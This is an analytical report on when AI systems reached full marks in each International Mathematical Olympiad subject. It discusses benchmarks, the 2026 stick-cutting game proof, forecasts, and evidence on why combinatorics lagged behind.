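In *Conjecturing*, Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025) tried to measure guessing an answer separately from proving it. They collected 457 problems, 355 from the Putnam and 102 from CombiBench, and removed the conclusions. For example, a problem asking for a proof that a collection has at most 2n − 1 subsets would become one asking for the largest possible number of subsets.

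A model then had to write the problem as a Lean statement, with or without the answer supplied. A language model judged whether the statement contained the right answer. GPT-4.1 succeeded 78.8% of the time when it had the answer and 26.7% when it had to find it. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 80.3% to 30.6%. With ten attempts, both models found about 60% of the missing answers.

Both models did far worse when asked for only the answer in Lean code, with success rates below 4%. These rates don't reliably measure how well the models guess, because they often wrote definitions or lemmas instead of an answer, and the automatic check accepted only answers that Lean could match to the official one by its definitions.

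The study gives good evidence that finding an answer is a real obstacle for models, and that tests which supply the answer overstate what a model can do. Its evidence about combinatorics is weaker, because most of the problems are undergraduate ones from other fields, the main results aren't split by subject, and neither model is as capable as the reasoning models that reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

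Guessing can't explain every failure either, because AlphaProof missed the 2024 snail problem even with the right answer.

### Turning a problem into a game

If models can't picture an object, they can experiment with it on a computer. In *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning*, Drori, Longhitano and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite combinatorics problems as small computer games with positions, moves and rewards. A reinforcement learning program played each game at several sizes to find good strategies. Language models then described what happened and used the descriptions to write a proof.

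Drori and colleagues claim that this produced a complete proof of the snail problem. They sometimes write as if it solved both of the 2024 combinatorics problems, but in their detailed results they claim only this one and report no proof for the self-counting sequence problem.

The proof went through two checks. Models translated it into Lean, confirmed that the code compiled, and translated it back into English to see whether the meaning had changed. A mathematician who had marked olympiads then read both versions. This reading was essential because otherwise only a language model would have compared the formal statement with the original. The team ran the checks itself, months after the solution became public, though it says the models had no internet access and that their training data ended before the 2024 IMO.

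The claim is plausible, but outside confirmation would be valuable. On ComBench, ten newer models made 40 attempts at the snail problem and never earned full marks. Those models had no simulated games to learn from, so both results can be right.

The snail problem also suits the method unusually well, because simulation can find a route that always works in three attempts, and the proof that two aren't enough takes only a few lines. Drori and colleagues acknowledge that simulation is better at showing that a score is attainable than that nothing beats it. Their system can't handle problems that need an invariant or involve very large spaces. On the tiling problem, experiments with 4 × 4 and 9 × 9 grids might well have revealed the twisted pattern, but they wouldn't have supplied the chains and marks.

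The team's wider result is that correct answers rose from 3 to 7 out of 9 combinatorics problems. This result covers answers, not proofs, and counts a problem as answered if any of eight methods got it right.

### The stick-cutting game of 2026

Problem 3 of 2026 is the strongest evidence against the invention view, because it also requires an answer, a construction and a matching bound, and models got full marks on it. The first player marks at most n points on a stick of length 1, and then the second player marks at most n more. The players cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with the first player going first. The task is to find the largest total length that the first player can guarantee.

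The answer is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). With one mark each, the first player can guarantee 2/3 by dividing the stick in the ratio 1 : 2. With two marks each, the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 guarantees 4/7. With n marks each, the first player makes n + 1 segments, each twice as long as the one before.

Both players should always take the longest piece left. If the pieces in order of length are x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃ and so on, the first player finishes ahead by

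G = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ − x₄) + … + x₂ₙ₊₁,

where any unused marks count as pieces of length 0. The first player's share is (1 + G)/2, so it is enough to show that the best guaranteed lead is 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

Chen first shows how the second player can keep the lead that small. The first player's n + 1 segments form 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups, including the empty one, with total lengths between 0 and 1, so two of these totals differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). The second player sets aside any segments the two groups share, lays the groups side by side, and cuts each wherever the other has a cut. This produces pairs of equal pieces and a leftover no longer than the difference between the groups. Halving the remaining segments creates more equal pairs. Each pair cancels in the formula for G, so the lead is no greater than the leftover.

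To show that the doubling division guarantees this lead, Chen draws a network with a point for each original segment and one extra point. He links the segments that x₁ and x₂ came from, then the segments that x₃ and x₄ came from, and so on. He then links the segment that the last piece came from to the extra point. The network has n + 2 points and only n + 1 links, so some connected part contains no loop.

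The points in that part split into two groups, with every link going from one group to the other. The groups' total lengths differ by at most G, because each link contributes at most the difference between its two pieces. But with lengths in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : …, the total lengths of two different groups always differ by at least the shortest segment, which is 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

This network is as much an invention as the marks in the tiling problem, though Chen also gives a shorter proof for the doubling division that doesn't need it. Chen gives a stick in five segments on which every version of a natural strategy for the second player fails. That strategy is to keep working on the two longest pieces, either halving one or cutting it to match the other.

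GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 both got full marks on this problem in Cline's test, and Huawei and Xiaohongshu claimed full marks in the contest itself. Each result is open to some doubt, but it is unlikely that all four are wrong. So at least some 2026 models can guess an answer, find a construction and prove a bound on a problem where the median contestant scored 0.

The tiling problem is still harder in two ways. The first two cases of the stick game give 2/3 and 4/7, which suggest powers of two, while the smallest grids in the tiling problem suggest the wrong formula. The second player's strategy in the stick game relies on comparing the totals of many groups, which Chen calls a standard argument, whereas the tiling proof needs a much less obvious link between tiles and chains. The British team scored 8 out of 42 on the stick game and 0 out of 42 on the tiling problem the year before, which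 fits this comparison.

The stick game thus shows that models can invent at olympiad level, but they may still fail when small cases are misleading and no standard argument fits. Testing this would take several new problems as hard as the tiling problem, including some in algebra or number theory. If models failed equally often in every subject, the obstacle would be invention in general rather than anything specific to combinatorics.

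## What the order of subjects says about the human skill range

AI systems solved a hard algebra problem at the IMO two years before they solved a hard combinatorics problem. If only general reasoning models count, the gap shrinks to a year or less. It is disputed whether the order reflects which human abilities are hardest to match, or only which tools developers had built by 2024.

### Dating the crossings

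We can compare the subjects by dating each difficulty level to the first IMO at which an AI system fully solved a new problem at least that hard. Problems 1 and 4 count as easy, 2 and 5 as medium, and 3 and 6 as hard. The years in brackets are for general reasoning models alone, and every date falls in July.

| Subject | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 2024 (2025) | 2025 (2025) | No problem since 2024 |
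| Algebra | 2024 (2025) | 2024 (2025) | 2024 (no problem since) |
| Number theory | 2024 (2025) | 2024 (2025) | 2025 (2025) |
| Combinatorics | 2025 (2025) | 2026 (2026) | 2026 (2026) |

Geometry trails algebra here only because the 2024 paper had a single, easy geometry problem. A better date for geometry is January 2024, when AlphaGeometry achieved a near-gold result on past problems it had not trained on.

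| Crossings compared | Months apart |
|---|---|
| Near-gold geometry and hard combinatorics | 30 |
| Hard algebra and hard combinatorics | 24 |
| Easy algebra and easy combinatorics | 12 |
| General models: hard number theory and hard combinatorics | 12 |
| The same, with problem 3 of 2025 treated as medium | 0 |
| General models: easy problems in all four subjects | 0 |

A yearly exam can only give rough dates. An ability first seen in one July's exam may have appeared at any time since the previous July, so two crossings 12 months apart in the table could really be a few days or almost two years apart. The 24-month gap between algebra and combinatorics may also be too long, because the only hard combinatorics problem of 2025 was exceptionally hard, and that year's systems might have solved a more typical hard problem.

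The algebra date also has a weakness, because AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems. In Epoch AI's preview of the 2025 contest, Burnham considers the extra time unimportant because engineers can usually speed up a method that works.

The 2026 date for hard combinatorics depends mainly on results from Xiaohongshu and Huawei. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported Xiaohongshu's score on 22 July, but Evan Chen had finished his solution notes for the 2026 problems by 17 July. Whether the problems were still new to the systems therefore depends on when the systems produced their proofs and whether they could search the web.

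*Premieră mondială* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, reports that the IMO's organisers graded both companies' solutions. The article gives the wrong year for AlphaProof's silver-medal result, so it is not the most careful source. It also reports that agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded Deedy Das's test of four other models. One of those models was Anthropic's own, so the test is weak support for the date.

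### What forecasters expected of combinatorics

The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded competing forecasts about the IMO in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). A juror from the Romanian Master of Mathematics, another olympiad, added predictions by subject in the comments. Burnham made his forecasts shortly before the 2025 IMO.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
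| Christiano: 4% that an AI solves the hardest problem of any IMO from 2022 to 2025 | None did, by his definition |
| Christiano: 8% for a gold medal in those years; Yudkowsky: at least 16% | Gold in 2025 |
| Juror: over 50% that AI can solve easy combinatorics problems by 2024 | No such problem in 2024; solved in 2025 |
| Burnham: 70% that AlphaProof wins gold in 2025 | Google's gold came from a prose model |
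| Burnham: 60% that a language model solves three problems in 2025 | Google's and OpenAI's each solved five |
| Burnham: 5% that a language model solves problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | Problem 3 solved |

Christiano defined the "hardest" problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those two cases, it was problem 3. The 2024 exam met the second condition, so the hardest problem was problem 3, about a self-counting sequence, which no system solved. Without that condition, it would have been problem 6, a functional equation that AlphaProof solved, though not within exam time.

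In the same discussion, Christiano suggested choosing the hardest problem for machines by preferring combinatorics, then number theory, then algebra, then geometry. The dates came in the reverse order: geometry in January 2024, then hard algebra, hard number theory and hard combinatorics in successive Julys. This partly answers the objection that people noticed the weakness in combinatorics only after the failures, since at least one forecaster had named the subject two years earlier.

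The juror's comment was even closer to what happened. Using the 2015 IMO as an example, the juror argued that a dedicated AI might score 35 points without getting anywhere near solving problem 6, which was combinatorics. Ten years later, the leading systems scored 35 and missed problem 6, again a combinatorics problem. The juror had imagined special solvers for geometry, equations in whole numbers and functional equations, but most of the 2025 systems wrote ordinary prose. The prediction of special solvers held only for geometry, where a combination of AlphaGeometry and an older algebraic method had solved 27 of the 30 test problems by April 2024, more than the average gold medallist.

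Almost all of the 70% chance Burnham gave AlphaProof came from the case where the exam had at most one hard combinatorics problem. By his count, only three of the previous ten IMOs had two combinatorics problems at least as hard as the snail problem, so most exams meet that condition. The event he gave a 5% chance did happen, but only because problem 3 was unusually easy for its position. He had written "maybe next year" about harder problems and creative solutions, and the stick-cutting game of 2026 fits that remark well.

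These forecasters predicted the order of subjects better than the speed of progress. Christiano thought an AI gold medal by 2025 was unlikely, and Burnham expected language models to solve about three problems, but they solved five.

### Do closed languages come first and new ideas last?

One interpretation is that AI reaches human level first in subjects where problems can be stated in a small, fixed language and a program can check every step, and last where a solver has to invent a new way to describe the problem.

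Burnham comes close to this view in his preview. He points out that none of the seven solutions in the official marking guide looks like AlphaProof's case-by-case proof of the 2024 functional equation. He thought the two combinatorics problems that year could not be solved by brute force in this way, and that contestants had to understand some deeper structure to make progress. He gave the snail problem to OpenAI's o4-mini-high 100 times, and it failed every time.

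The part about proof checkers explains why AI progressed early in geometry, but not why it progressed late in combinatorics. Lean checks proofs in algebra, number theory and combinatorics equally strictly, so its checker can't account for the difference between them. Google's and OpenAI's models also reached gold in 2025 without writing their proofs in a formal language. The part about invention is more promising, and there is relevant evidence from outside the olympiad.

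Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, had 19 models write problems for one another. Each model wrote 30, spread evenly over six areas of mathematics, and made them harder in a further round. Every other model then tried to solve them. After a checking model had thrown out 11 faulty problems, 559 remained. To rate the models, the researchers assumed that a solver of ability s solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

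P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d))).

A solver whose ability equals the problem's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time.

Other models failed most often on discrete mathematics problems. They solved 82.5% of these on average, compared with 92.2% in probability and statistics, the easiest area. Their failure rate was therefore more than twice as high in discrete mathematics.

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation much like the invention view. They suggest that hard discrete problems are often short and easy to verify, but the solver has to find the right way to count before any standard method applies. For example, 17 of the 19 models solved a topology problem by GPT-5.2 that used advanced theory, but only 11 solved its two-sentence question about colouring a regular 12-gon with three colours.

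The colouring question is an imperfect example because Burnside's lemma is a standard method for counting colourings when those that differ only by a rotation or reflection count as the same. The lemma takes the number of colourings that each of the 24 symmetries leaves unchanged and averages these numbers. With fixed colour counts and rules about neighbours, this takes careful bookkeeping, so some models may have failed because of bookkeeping errors rather than for lack of an idea.

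Xu and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a ranking of fields. A new topology problem is harder to write correctly because it has to be consistent with a lot of background theory, so models may simply be better at writing hard problems in discrete mathematics. The six areas also don't match the olympiad subjects, since number theory is missing and geometry means topology and curved spaces rather than triangles and circles. *MathDuels* is only moderate evidence that models were still weak in combinatorics in early 2026.

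### Research problems and what they select for

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, mostly in combinatorics and number theory. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Nature*, in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that in May 2026 an OpenAI chatbot solved one that was 80 years old. If models can solve such problems, it seems odd to call combinatorics the last subject they will master.

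But the number of solved Erdős problems in each subject is weak evidence of where AI is strongest. Suppose a list has 900 problems in combinatorics and number theory and 100 in other subjects. If a system solves 45 of the 900 (5%) and 10 of the 100 (10%), combinatorics and number theory make up 82% of its successes, even though its success rate is twice as high in the other subjects. A fair comparison needs the number of attempts in each subject and some measure of difficulty.

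Many of Erdős's questions take only a sentence or two to state, so researchers can easily give hundreds of them to a model. Some have stayed open mainly because few people tried them. Solving a neglected problem may take only a known method that nobody had applied, which is useful but doesn't show the kind of invention that the tiling problem needed. Neglect probably doesn't explain why the 80-year-old problem stayed open, since *Nature*'s headline described researchers as astonished.

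First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, avoided some of this selection. Ten researchers from a broad range of specialities each supplied a question they had solved but not published. Thirty mathematicians reviewed the answers of four AI systems. The best system, from ETH Zurich, solved six of the ten problems, and three went unsolved.

Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team found that the systems sometimes lacked one critical and unexpected idea, and at other times had the right approach but didn't get all the details to work. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, but were not clearly harder.

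This fits the invention view if "last" means furthest from published work rather than in any particular subject. However, it is a judgement about only three problems. The rules also excluded unreleased systems, so the results describe the public models of June 2026, not the strongest models at the time.

### Did general models erase the order?

A rival interpretation is that the order reflected the tools of 2024 and has largely disappeared. Burnham holds this view about geometry. He considers AlphaGeometry2 too specialised, and its domain too constrained, to reveal much about AI in general. He observes that language models usually convert a figure into coordinates and work through pages of algebra. They do not use the deduction engine that put geometry ahead.

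The dates support his view. General models were first recorded solving easy problems in all four subjects, and medium problems in three of them, in the same month. Without specialised programs, nobody would have called geometry the first subject in which AI succeeded. In Cline's 2026 test, general models lost almost as many marks on the geometry problem as on the stick-cutting game.

General models in 2025 scored about 25 points lower in combinatorics than in number theory on IMO-AnswerBench, so the tools of 2024 can't explain that gap. Cline's test suggests that the gap had nearly closed a year later, but it compared only four problems, and the *MathDuels* results suggest that the gap remained. General models therefore erased geometry's lead, but they still lagged in combinatorics in 2025 and may not have fully caught up since.

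### Is it just what people find hard?

A third interpretation is that AI and people find roughly the same problems hard, and that combinatorics came last because it supplied the hardest ones. Burnham's review of the 2025 results for Epoch AI best supports this. The five problems that AI solved were the five rated least difficult. He also found that the models' proofs of problems 3, 4 and 5 followed the same straightforward route that people take. If models and people use similar methods, they should get stuck on similar problems.

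Using the earlier contest table, we can pair each problem that the leading systems solved with each one they missed in the same year, and compare how hard the two were for the human team. In 2024, the solved problem was easier for the team in five of the eight pairs, harder in two and equally hard in one, which is not much better than chance. In 2025, the solved problem was easier in all five pairs.

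In Cline's data for 2026, the six problems fall in nearly the same order whether they are ranked by the marks that eight models lost or by the median human mark. The rank correlation is 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that difficulty for general models matches difficulty for humans more closely than it did for the specialised systems of 2024.

Some inequalities are clear exceptions. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* points out that problem 3 of the 2005 IMO has a one-line machine proof if someone has written a tactic that looks for sums of squares. Christiano agreed that many inequalities in three variables are hard for people and easy for machines. His impression was that they had become less likely to appear among the hardest problems, because more contestants had learned to solve them mechanically. The exam may therefore have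 become harder for mechanical methods, though nobody intended to make it harder for AI.

Shared difficulty also doesn't explain the gap between number theory and combinatorics on IMO-AnswerBench, unless the combinatorics problems were harder than their labels imply.

### How wide is the range from easy to hard?

In combinatorics, AI took one year to move from the easiest olympiad problems to the hardest, starting with the covering-lines problem of 2025 and reaching the stick-cutting game of 2026. In algebra there was no measurable gap, because AlphaProof solved both an easy problem and a hard one at its first IMO.

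Across all systems, the delay between subjects was 24 to 30 months, longer than the delay between easy and hard problems in combinatorics. A problem's subject therefore affected when AI systems could solve it more than its difficulty did. Among general models, the subjects were at most 12 months apart, about the same as the delay between easy and hard combinatorics problems. Most contestants on a team can solve the easy problems, but almost nobody can solve the hard ones.

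A perfect IMO score puts AI at the top of the human range, but it can't establish Das's claim, quoted in The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), that the AI frontier "has officially moved well past IMO math". Seven contestants also had perfect scores, and the exam gives no credit beyond 42 points. To show that it had passed the best contestants in combinatorics, AI would have to solve new problems that they can't. The 2025 tiling problem was close to such a test, since almost no contestant solved it, and the leading AI systems all failed it.
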